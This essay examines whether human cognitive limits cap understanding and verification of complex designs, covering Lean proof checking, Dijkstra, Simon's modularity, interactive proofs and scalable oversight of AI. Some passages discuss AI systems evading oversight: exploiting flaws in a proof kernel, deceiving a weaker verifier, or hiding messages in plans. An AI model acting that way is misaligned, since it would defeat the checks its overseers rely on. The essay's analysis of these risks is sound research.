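# Human cognitive limits, the understanding of complex designs, and the verification of AI systems

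## What it means to understand a design and to verify one

People depend on designs that no one person can hold in mind, such as large computer programs, processors and mathematical proofs of several thousand pages. They have usually coped by dividing the work among many people and relying on notation and computers. Researchers who study human cognitive limits ask whether, even with these methods, human intelligence limits how well people can understand such designs and how rigorously they can check them. The question matters for AI safety because AI systems are themselves such designs and now produce others. A limit on what people can check could therefore limit how capable an AI system can become while its makers can still supervise it.

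People can check that a proof is correct without understanding it, as happened in November 2026. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the 1859 Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. In plain terms, the hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, a function that encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, 2026). Alpöge published no paper, only 17 million lines of code for a computer to check. A day later the maintainers of the checking software certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) and added that they looked forward to work explaining its new ideas. Nobody had that explanation yet. By 22 November Michael Rubinstein,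 a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had drafted a 265-page reader's guide, but he notes on the web page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the guide still relies on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove.

### Comprehension, verification and specification

A *specification* is an exact statement of what a design must do. *Verification* means establishing that the design meets its specification. *Comprehension* means knowing why the design works, well enough to predict what a change to it would do.

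A routine with five instructions can put four different numbers in ascending order. Each instruction compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if the larger comes first. The pairs of positions are, in order, 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and 2 and 3. The specification is that the routine must end with the same four numbers it started with, in ascending order.

Four numbers can arrive in only 24 different orders, so anyone can verify the routine without understanding it, by running it on all 24 and checking the results. Understanding it means knowing why it works. The first two instructions put the smaller number of each pair in positions 1 and 3, so the smallest of all four is in one of those positions, and the third instruction moves it to position 1. The fourth instruction moves the largest to position 4 for the same reason, and the last puts the two middle numbers in order.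 A person who knows this can predict, without running anything, that if someone deletes the last instruction, the outer numbers will still be correct but the middle two will be in the wrong order for 16 of the 24 starting orders.

The same person may then mistype a position when entering the routine, and so understand the plan perfectly but have a program that does not work. The specification can also be wrong. If it omits the words "the same four numbers", a routine that ignores its input and always prints 1, 2, 3, 4 will pass. A specification can also exist without any design, as when the exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis was added to the software's library before anyone had a proof. Only verification cannot be done alone, because it needs a specification to check against.

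People can verify something without fully understanding it, and this did not begin with AI. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of one of his own proofs, about which he had "some small lingering doubts". The team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it, as de Moura (2026) recounts in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*.

Some designs work even though people neither understand them nor have a specification for them. In *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026), Stepan Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, discusses neural networks (programs that learn large tables of numbers from examples) that beat grandmasters at chess and others that tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. No one can tell from the numbers what chess insight wins the games, but chess has exact rules, so anybody can check whether the program won.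 Nobody has an exact definition of which pictures show a cat, so people can test the second program on examples but cannot verify it in the sense used here.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, makes a different distinction in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman accepts theorems that software has checked, but calls this basically an appeal to authority and does not claim to *know* them before studying them personally. This describes most people's position fairly well, but it mainly concerns who did the checking. A person can run the check at home without understanding any of the proof, or know the idea of a proof by heart while relying on a colleague for the details.

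### Three ceiling claims

A *ceiling claim* is a claim that the intelligence of designers or checkers limits how much they can understand or how rigorous they can be. People make at least three such claims, and they often argue for one but conclude another.

The *single-mind claim* is that there are designs that no single person can understand, however able they are and however long they study. The *group claim* is that there are designs that no organised group can understand, even with good notation, a division of labour and computers. The *oversight claim* is that people cannot verify systems more capable than themselves.

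Of the two claims about comprehension, the one about groups is much stronger. If no group can comprehend a design, no individual can either, but a group can comprehend a design that no individual can. This is possible if each member knows one part and the parts interact weakly, which engineers call modularity. Some member can then predict the effect of any given change, even if different changes need different members.

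The oversight claim is about verification, so it can be false even if the single-mind claim is true. To understand a design, one person, or a group whose members can combine what they know, has to put the parts together, but verification can be done in separate pieces. The definition of a proof that Nesterov takes from David Hilbert shows why. A proof is a list of statements in which every entry is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, one of the form *A* and one of the form *if A then B*, which together give *B*. To check the nine-millionth entry, a checker needs only the list of axioms and at most two earlier entries, not the plan of the proof. A thousand people could share the work, or one machine could do all of it, and checking one entry takes the same ability in a proof of ten lines as in a proof of ten million.

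So a person who relies on the result has to understand the rule for a single step and the last line, which states what was proved. Neither gets harder to understand when the proof is longer or its finder is smarter. For many problems, checking an answer also takes much less work than finding it. The Riemann proof refutes the broadest form of the oversight claim, since people verified a proof that no person had managed to produce.

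This example refutes only part of the oversight claim, because people verified one product of an AI system rather than the system itself. The product came with a proof and had a specification that experts had vetted. Verifying that the system will behave acceptably in whatever situation it meets would need an exact statement of acceptable behaviour and a proof about the system's inner workings. A defender of the oversight claim can concede the point about such products and still maintain the claim about systems, which matters more for AI safety.

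### How a proof assistant works

Exhaustive checking quickly becomes impractical as designs grow. A routine that sorts 20 numbers can receive them in about 2.4 billion billion different orders, and testing every order at a billion per second would take about 77 years. To verify anything larger, people need a proof that covers all cases together, and if the proof is long, they need a machine to check it.

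Mathematicians do not normally write proofs in Hilbert's form, because they skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. A *proof assistant* is software in which someone writes out every step so that a computer can check it, and *formalization* means translating an ordinary proof into that form. The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its users have built a shared library called Mathlib, whose theorems any new proof can cite. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts the library's size at nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines.

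One of de Moura's examples shows the procedure: the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd.

1. The user writes the statement in Lean's formal language. This includes the definition of "odd": a whole number *n* is odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*.
2. Lean displays the goal that remains to be proved and the facts available. The user enters commands called *tactics*, each of which turns the goal into something simpler. Here one tactic extracts *k* from *n* = 2*k* + 1, another proposes 2*k*² + 2*k* as the number that will show *n*² to be odd, and a third does the algebra: (2*k* + 1)² = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1.
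3. From the tactics Lean assembles a complete proof in a much more basic language, with nothing left out.
4. A small program called the *kernel* goes through this complete proof and accepts or rejects it.

If the user tries to prove that 3 is odd by offering *k* = 2, the kernel rejects the attempt, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

Nobody has to trust anything that happens before the fourth step. *Trust*, a guide to what Lean's users rely on, explains that a tactic can be as complicated as its programmer likes, because all it can do is give the kernel a proof to check. The kernel rejects a faulty proof, whether it comes from a tactic, a careless mathematician or an AI system whose reasoning no one can follow. The design goes back to a 1972 program by the computer scientist Robin Milner, and it can reduce the code people have to trust to an amount one person can read. The trusted core of one proof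 assistant, HOL Light, is about 400 lines long, according to *Formally Verified Mathematics*, a 2014 survey by Jeremy Avigad and John Harrison.

People also have to trust the statement being proved. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of The Lean Language Reference, states that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement anyone meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Two lines of Lean appear to state this, but they are false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A competent reader spots this error quickly, but such errors are harder to find in a long statement. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification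 of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and the definitions needed just to state it run to around 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the difficult ones. However good the kernel is, the limits of a single mind still matter because people have to check the specification.

"Only the kernel and the statement" is also a slight simplification. Even after the strictest check, according to the Lean Language Reference, a user still makes assumptions that include the soundness of Lean's logic and of the tools that isolate the proof and compare the statements. *Trust* adds the hardware and the operating system. The logic is the least worrying of these. Earlier work had shown that it is consistent if and only if standard set theory with an added axiom, which supplies certain very large infinite sets, is consistent.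 *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) established a closer connection between the two systems.

Kernels do have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, made with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it because the kernel was missing a check, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a minimal example. But nanoda, a second kernel by a different programmer, had also accepted the false proof. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, writes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed, and he argues for putting less into the kernel. De Moura replies that the false proof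 needed two unrelated bugs in two programs, and that the copy of nanoda was out of date. One incident isn't enough to settle the disagreement, but Paulson's advice to keep kernels small seems sensible either way.

Lean's developers have since added kernels that come with their own proofs of correctness. For the first of these, con-leche, Claude wrote a proof under human supervision that the kernel cannot accept a contradiction. De Moura acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that this proof assumes the consistency of set theory and was checked by Lean's official kernel, so some trust is still required. This work bears on the oversight claim because a system more capable than its checkers might look for a flaw in the kernel instead of a proof. The Lean manual therefore tells users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. Joachim Breitner, who led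 the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try this without being asked. If one does, its target will be a small program that people can study for years, which puts defenders in a better position than if they had to outwit the system itself.

Engineers can use the same method to verify a program or a chip. They describe it in mathematical terms, and the claim that it meets its specification becomes a theorem like any other, as Avigad and Harrison point out. The proof covers the description, but no kernel can check whether the physical device matches that description.

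### What evidence could settle the claims

A claim that something cannot be done is easier to refute than to support, because one clear success refutes it, while a failure may only mean that people had too little time or the wrong tools. Nobody could explain the Riemann proof after two weeks, but we can infer almost nothing about the group claim from that.

Philosophical argument is the only kind of evidence that could establish the single-mind or group claim for all designs at once, since no collection of cases can. But its conclusions depend heavily on what counts as understanding, and it can show that a limit exists without showing where it is. Laboratory experiments can measure how much one person can hold in mind or check without error, and so support the single-mind claim. However, results from a subject working alone for an hour are poor evidence about what an organised group could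 do in ten years.

Complexity theory is the mathematical study of how much computation a problem requires. It is relevant to the oversight claim because its theorems can establish exactly when a weak checker can verify the answer of a much stronger solver, even one that tries to deceive it. These theorems apply to problems with exact specifications, and they do not address comprehension.

In mathematics, specifications are usually clear and errors tend to surface eventually, so its history can show what groups managed that individuals could not, and how often they were wrong. Engineering tests whether the specification itself was right, which mathematics mostly does not. After an accident, investigators can often tell whether a system broke its specification or met it and failed anyway. Better verification would have prevented only the first kind of failure.

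Two kinds of evidence concern AI directly. The first comes from research on *scalable oversight*, methods intended to let weaker judges supervise stronger systems. In these experiments, the experimenters know the right answer and the judge does not. This is the closest we have to a direct test of the oversight claim, but it only works on questions that somebody can already answer, so the results have to be extrapolated to systems more capable than any person. The second kind comes from studies of current AI systems. These examine real systems directly and can show which properties people are able to verify today, but not that the same methods will work on later systems.

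## Arguments for and against a fixed limit on human understanding

Philosophers who argue about the limits of understanding mostly ask whether some kinds of things are impossible for a human mind to grasp. Computer scientists have worried more that designs have too many parts to understand. For anything people build or train, the computer scientists' worry is much better supported.

### Cognitive closure

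The best-known argument for a limit on the kinds of things humans can understand is about consciousness. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that people will never find out how a brain made of cells that feel nothing can produce experience. He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. A monkey's mind, for example, is presumably closed to the idea of an electron, even though electrons are real. This closure is only relative, because humans can understand electrons. Closure is absolute if no possible mind can grasp the property or theory.

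McGinn credits this general view to the linguist Noam Chomsky, among others. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), Chomsky divided questions into *problems*, which human minds are in principle equipped to solve, and *mysteries*, which systematically elude them. McGinn expects there to be mysteries because minds evolved, as bodies did, and nobody expects one kind of body to be able to do everything.

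To show that consciousness is a mystery, McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, and then considers how people might find that property. Introspection reveals their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain. Studying the brain relies on the senses, which present things laid out in space, and McGinn thinks no spatial property could make the connection between brain and experience intelligible. He also thinks inference does not help, because scientists need only physical concepts to explain physical data, and so never have a reason to introduce the concept that is missing.

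In *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, Asier Arias Domínguez (2019) objects that McGinn's case is an intuition rather than an argument. That seems a little harsh, since McGinn does give steps, but the most important one relies on readers trying and failing to imagine a perceptible property that would remove the mystery. In *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, Erhan Demircioğlu argues that McGinn's reasons for thinking people cannot find the solution conflict with his claim that a naturalistic solution exists. A conflict could arise because, if no concept that explains the physical world could also explain consciousness, it is unclear in what sense the missing property is natural.

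The historical record also counts against such claims. John Locke argued on similar grounds that humans could never have a true science of matter, and McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds the example of the vitalists, who believed that chemistry and physics could never account for life. This record deserves some weight, but it is a biased sample, because a question that people can never answer would not appear in it as a success.

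Even if McGinn is right, very little follows for designs, because greater intelligence would not remove the limit he describes. He expects our descendants to be just as stumped, even with larger frontal lobes, if they still form their concepts from perception and introspection. Jerry Fodor wrote in *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, his review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, that either we are not smart enough or we are smart in the wrong way, and that these may amount to the same thing. The difference matters to someone checking a design, since more people and better tools can help with the first problem.

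McGinn's argument also depends on a feature peculiar to consciousness. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) quotes a later passage in which he denies that our minds can understand conscious states as products of the brain's components. A program, by contrast, is entirely the product of its components, and somebody knows the rule for each one, though people may not know how the components together produce the result. A neural network that plays chess might conceivably use a concept no human can form, but McGinn's argument gives no particular reason to expect this.

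### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are *universal explainers*, meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. A forum page, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, reprints his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if brains lack only speed or memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. A limitation that no machine could remedy would mean that part of the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

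The first half of the dilemma relies on Alan Turing's discovery that a sufficiently general computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that the brain is a computer of this kind. In *The Deutsch Files II*, he told Naval (2024) that aliens might have faster computers with more memory, but could not have computers that do anything ours cannot. In the podcast episode *David Deutsch*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that if some concept needed a special piece of brain, engineers could build a device that computes the same signals and connect it to a brain that lacks the piece.

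The second half of the argument is weaker, because a thing can have a natural explanation that only some minds can grasp, which is what McGinn means by relative closure. Deutsch's real answer to McGinn is therefore the add-on device, which shifts his claim from people as they are to what they could become. One commenter on the forum page accepts that a future self with an enlarged brain might understand anything, but doubts that this future self could explain it to the present one. Enlarged brains also will not be available to the people who have to approve a design next year.

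Being able to compute something is also different from understanding it. Another commenter says that with unlimited paper and time, he could probably calculate a certain enormous number by following the rules, but still couldn't tell himself any story about the result. Deutsch treats universal explanation as something more than universal computation, so Turing's result does not establish it and it needs separate support. Deutsch told Patel that his view is philosophical and that no experiment could prove it wrong. He argues that anyone who calls something impossible must explain why, and that people who claim limits on understanding never have a good explanation. Mathematicians do have such an explanation for undecidable questions, which no procedure can settle. But Deutsch says that if a law of physics contained an undecidable function, physicists could still write the function down and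 study its properties without being able to evaluate it.

This is a good reason not to assume a limit on the kinds of things people can understand, but it falls well short of showing that there is none. The universality of computation better supports claims about what people can verify than claims about what they can understand. A universal computer can, by definition, check a proof in Hilbert's form step by step. So even if Deutsch is wrong about explanation, only excessive length could prevent people with machines from checking such a proof.

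Deutsch accepts that some tasks would take too long. His example is finding the shortest route through many cities, which in some cases would take longer than the age of the universe. A computer also could not simulate the whole universe, because it would run out of memory and time, even though the task is computable in principle. One person has much less time. Reading the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, every day, would take about 16 years.

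Universality also does not rule out error as a limit. Deutsch told Naval that there is no limit to the number of mistakes people can make, and that most of the work in a scientific experiment goes into anticipating them. In *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016), he agreed with Harris that nobody has time to check everyone's work. He said he takes a doctor's advice because he assumes that the process behind it corrected errors roughly as he would have. This is sensible, but it means that even a universal explainer acts mostly on things he has neither understood nor checked.

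### Too many parts

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra started from these practical limits. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) wrote, "As a slow-witted human being I have a very small head," and he thought programmers who ignored this would fail. His argument has two parts, one about correctness and one about comprehension.

Suppose a program has *N* parts and each is correct with probability *p*. The chance that the whole program is correct is then, in Dijkstra's words, "something like" *p*ᴺ. If faults arise independently, the chance is at most *p*ᴺ, because programmers can still join correct parts together wrongly. If faults cluster, perhaps because one programmer misread the specification in the same way throughout, the chance can be higher. With *p* = 0.999, *p*ᴺ is about 37% for a program of 1,000 parts and about one in 22,000 for a program of 10,000 parts.

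| Faults per part | 1,000 parts | 10,000 parts | 100,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Each row of the table repeats the row above it, shifted one column to the right. A programmer who makes a tenth as many mistakes can therefore write a program ten times as long with the same confidence. Greater ability raises the limit on length, but there is still a limit at any fixed level of ability. A second reader who catches nine faults in ten has the same effect as a tenfold better programmer, and a third such reader adds another tenfold improvement. Three ordinary people can therefore be more reliable than one brilliant person, provided that they don't all overlook the same faults, which is doubtful because some faults are hard for everybody to see. A proof assistant largely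 avoids the problem of length because its kernel checks the ten-thousandth step as reliably as the first.

Testing cannot show that a long program is correct either, because nobody can try every case. Dijkstra's example was a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers, which would have needed more than 10,000 years to work through every pair. He concluded that nobody can show such a device is correct while treating it as a black box. The checker has to examine its internal structure, so verification depends partly on what that structure is like.

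The most obvious way to understand a program from the inside is to go through it step by step and consider every case, which Dijkstra calls enumeration. A program that makes 20 two-way choices in a row has 1,048,576 possible paths, so enumeration soon becomes impractical. But if the programmer states what each choice has to achieve and makes sure that both branches achieve it, a reader has only 40 branches to check, and afterwards needs to remember only what each choice does, not how. Dijkstra calls this abstraction and compares it to using a theorem without going through its proof again.

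Dijkstra concluded that programmers must shape their designs to fit the mind. In his 1972 lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, he suggested that they write only "intellectually manageable programs". He had heard that the effort needed to understand a program grows with the square of its length, but he believed that good abstractions could keep it proportional to length. He also called it an article of faith that people can satisfactorily solve only problems that divide neatly into parts.

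In the lecture, Dijkstra optimistically predicted that well before the end of the 1970s, programmers would be able to write the hardest systems of the day virtually free of bugs, for a few percent of what they cost then. That did not happen, and the bug in Lean's kernel in July 2026 shows that faults still get into small programs written by very careful people. His advice may still be right, since most programmers never followed it strictly, but so far it has only partly succeeded.

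An anecdote in Dijkstra's lecture bears on the dispute between McGinn and Deutsch. He gave experienced programmers a small problem, and none found the most elegant solution. They were so used to repetition with a counter that they could not think of repetition without one. Such a block might look like cognitive closure to the person who has it, but a different programming language could remove it. It therefore seems worth checking whether a different notation would make a design understandable before concluding that it is beyond human minds.

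### Why parts that interact weakly help

Dijkstra hoped that the effort of understanding a program could grow in proportion to its length. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1962) had already described the property that makes this possible in *The Architecture of Complexity*. In a *nearly decomposable* system, the parts form groups, with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. Over a short time, each group behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long time, it depends only on their aggregate behavior, so their inner details don't matter.

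Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, walls between rooms that insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, after a few hours the temperature is even within each room but still differs between rooms. After a few days it is even throughout the building. To predict what happens after the first few hours, one needs only one thermometer per room and can ignore the cubicles.

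In a design with 100 parts where any part can affect any other, there are 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs to consider. If the designers arrange the parts in ten modules of ten, there are only 495, made up of 450 pairs of parts within modules (45 in each) and 45 pairs of modules. This count replaces the 4,500 pairs of parts in different modules with the 45 pairs of modules, which is valid only if each module affects the others as a whole.

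The saving increases with size. A design with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs. If ten parts make a module, ten modules make a larger unit and ten of those units make the whole, there are only 4,995 pairs to study. Making the design ten times bigger multiplied the work by about a hundred without modules and by about ten with them, which is the difference between Dijkstra's square and his proportion. With modularity of this kind, no one has to study more than ten things together. (Psychologists have measured how many things a person can hold in mind, and the number is not large.)

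Simon also argued that modules make complex things quicker to build. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the telephone rings, the unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. If the chance of a call is 1% for each part added, he finishes an attempt with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 times in a million. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and finishes each with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about nine times in ten. Simon calculated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora.

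Apart from the numbers, this is Dijkstra's formula, but Hora always knows when a telephone call has spoiled a unit, while a programmer may not know that a module is faulty. Another of Simon's examples, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each, shows how much this matters. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the thief needs about 500, because the clicks let the thief check each dial separately. Modules help verification in the same way only if each has its own specification.

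Near-decomposability is also only approximate. Some heat passes between the rooms, so predictions that ignore it will be good for the next hour but poor for the next week. An approximation is often good enough for understanding a system. It is less often enough for verification, because a weak interaction that it ignores may cause a rare failure that the specification forbids.

Simon thought most complex systems in nature were nearly decomposable, but he recognised that the world might seem modular only because we fail to notice the parts that aren't. Complex systems without such a structure, he wrote, may "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because working out their behaviour would exceed our capacities of memory or computation. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that his picture predates chaos theory, and that many complexity theorists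 today would probably deny that social processes commonly have this structure. Computers have also improved enormously since 1962, so they can now handle some systems that were previously beyond the reach of computation.

### Designs that nobody shaped

Dijkstra's remedy needs a designer who is willing to follow it. When engineers train a neural network or let a machine search for a design, they select for performance and usually not for ease of understanding. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* contrasts the chess computer Deep Blue with large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Programmers wrote Deep Blue by hand, so a person can look at any piece of its code and see what it does and how it relates to the rest. A large language model may have no description that is both complete and short, because the machinery behind a single behaviour could be spread over a thousand places in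 it.

Training probably does not produce modules for the reason Simon thought evolution does. He argued that complex forms had time to evolve only where they could be assembled from simpler forms that were already stable. Training typically adjusts all of a network's numbers slightly, over and over, and no half-finished assembly falls apart in between, so Tempus's method of building without stable parts has no disadvantage. A network may still become modular for another reason, such as learning a task that has separable parts. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out, and Simon's warning applies to them too, because they may find only the parts that are tidy enough to recognize.

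A design without modules may still be understandable if it has some other regularity. Simon gives the example of a grid of 64 letters that can be described with 35 symbols because the same small blocks recur. He points out that a structure with no such repetition is its own simplest description. A superhuman mind might hold a longer description in memory than people can, but it could not find a simpler description of such a structure either.

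People can nevertheless understand a kind of thing without understanding every instance of it. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* compares a language model to a burning log. Nobody can say which splinter will become the first ember to float away, yet chemists understand fire. The page argues that intelligence is probably understandable in the same way, since the kind of brain that made stone axes later made nuclear reactors, which suggests a common principle. That seems plausible, and it gives reason for optimism about the science of intelligence. It is less help to someone who has to establish that a particular system will never do a particular thing, because that depends on the details of the individual system.

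In his lecture, Dijkstra advised programmers to decide what a convincing proof would look like and then build the program to suit it. He thought that if they wrote the program first, proving it correct would only be an extra burden. Engineers who train a network work in the order he warned against, since they have a working system before anyone asks what could be proved about it. His argument does not require a human designer, however. An AI system could also produce a program together with its proof, and people could refuse to accept the program without the proof.

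## When checking an answer is easier than finding it

A proof that comes with a program is a kind of *certificate*, which is extra information that makes an answer quick to check. Complexity theorists have worked out which kinds of questions have certificates for their answers, and what a checker can do without one.

### Certificates and the class NP

To confirm without help that 8,633 is not a prime number, a person can divide it by each prime, starting with 2, 3 and 5. The first 23 divisions leave a remainder, and the 24th, by 89, gives exactly 97. Someone who is given "89 × 97" as a certificate needs only one multiplication. The gap widens quickly for longer numbers. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of two primes with 1,000 digits each. A computer can check in a split second that they multiply to a given number, but finding them from that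 number is practically impossible.

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in *polynomial time*. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. *P* is the class of those that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most complexity theorists believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find, but nobody has proved it.

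The definition covers only "yes" answers. For example, an accountant might have six unpaid invoices, for $12, $19, $27, $35, $46 and $58, and want to know which of them a payment of $100 covers. The certificate is 19 + 35 + 46. If the payment is $101, no combination matches, and the obvious way to show this is to try all 64 combinations. With 60 invoices, the number of combinations would exceed a billion billion. No known kind of short certificate works for every "no" answer of this sort, and most theorists believe none exists. Claims that no such combination exists belong to a class called *co-NP*. A single counterexample refutes a false claim in this class, but a true claim may have no short certificate.

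Claims about safety are often easier to disprove than to confirm. One input that makes a program fail proves that the program is faulty, but a proof that it never fails has to account for every input. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives the example of a plan that might contain a hidden message. Even if there is no message, it is hard to confirm that by reading the plan.

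### Questioning a more powerful prover

A checker who has no certificate can sometimes ask questions instead. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing power questions an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier can choose questions at random. If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier. If it is false, any prover has only a very small chance of doing so.

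Suppose *x* and *y* are statements that are either true (1) or false (0), and a prover claims that "*x* or *y*" is true in all four possible cases. The claim is wrong because "*x* or *y*" is false when both statements are false. The verifier uses the expression *x* + *y* − *xy*, which equals 1 when "*x* or *y*" is true and 0 when it is false. The prover is then claiming that the expression's values in the four cases add up to 4, but they add up to 3.

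1. The verifier asks for a formula in *x* alone that gives the total over both values of *y*. The true formula is *x* + 1, which gives 1 and 2, making 3. A prover who wants 4 has to send something else, such as 2*x* + 1, which gives 1 and 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number for *x*, say 5. The prover's formula gives 11 there, but the true value is 6. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so unless the verifier happens to pick the meeting point, the prover has a new false claim to defend.
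3. The verifier asks for a formula in *y*, with *x* fixed at 5. The true one is 5 − 4*y*, whose two values add up to 6. The prover needs 11, so sends 6 − *y*.
4. The verifier picks a random number for *y*, say 3. The prover's formula gives 3. The verifier then works out the original expression, 5 + 3 − 15 = −7, and rejects the claim.

If the verifier picks from a million numbers each time, the prover gets away with the lie at most about twice in a million attempts. Each extra statement doubles the number of cases but adds only one round of questions. The verifier can therefore confirm that a formula has no exceptions among a billion billion cases in 60 rounds. (Longer formulas produce curves instead of lines, which can meet a few more times.)

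Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised this technique, and in 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to prove that IP = PSPACE. *IP* is the class of questions that interactive proofs can settle with a polynomial-time verifier. *PSPACE* is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and co-NP. A weak verifier can therefore check answers that it probably couldn't work out itself, even when the prover is trying to deceive it.

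This is about the most encouraging result in complexity theory for people who want to oversee a stronger system, but it requires an exact formula. In the last step the verifier evaluated the expression at *x* = 5, which is neither true nor false. A human judge could not say whether a plan is acceptable when one of its assumptions has a truth value of 5. Theorists therefore often represent human judgement as an *oracle*, which answers questions without showing how it reached the answers, as in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). According to *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), the theorem IP = PSPACE does not carry over to computations that consult an arbitrary oracle.

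### Where the advantage runs out

Some problems are probably too hard even for this kind of questioning. Ordinary chess has only finitely many positions, so theorists study a version played on boards of any size, and they have proved that deciding who wins takes exponential time in the worst case. The statement "this is the best move" comes with no supporting evidence, and in general checking it is no easier than finding the move. Most theorists believe that these problems lie outside PSPACE, so questioning one prover probably doesn't help. Questioning two provers who can't communicate with each other would be enough in principle. The theorem MIP = NEXP covers problems at least this hard, but it allows the provers unlimited computing power, which no real machine has.

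Rice's theorem rules out a perfect general checker for programs. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has that property.

Suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether a program ever prints a certain password. Given any program *P*, they could write a new program that runs *P* with its output hidden and then prints the password. The new program prints the password exactly when *P* halts, so the checker would reveal whether *P* halts. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved a form of Rice's theorem for tools that analyse and verify software.

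The theorem doesn't rule out verifying an advanced AI system, because it is about all programs, and designers can choose which ones to use. For instance, a program without loops or recursion always halts, and it is easy to check that a program has neither. Because harmful code is hard to spot in raw HTML, many websites accept only a simpler format in which users cannot write anything harmful. A more general policy is to require a proof with every program, which computer scientists call *proof-carrying code*. As a commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out, no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program computes a given function, but checking a supplied proof that it does is easy.

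The policy would require people to reject safe programs that nobody can prove safe, possibly including most large neural networks. Rice's theorem does not settle whether a program can be both very capable and practical to prove safe.

### The dispute over AI work

If AI systems do research, including research on how to make later AI systems safe, somebody has to judge whether the work is good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people won't be able to. A system more capable than people considers options they would not think of, and its plans take effect in a world that nobody fully understands. A plan that people could not have made themselves probably depends on facts they don't know, so they cannot work out all its results. Yudkowsky concludes that if an output is powerful enough to save the world,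 people cannot check it first and then use it safely. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who would not see why the air comes out cold.

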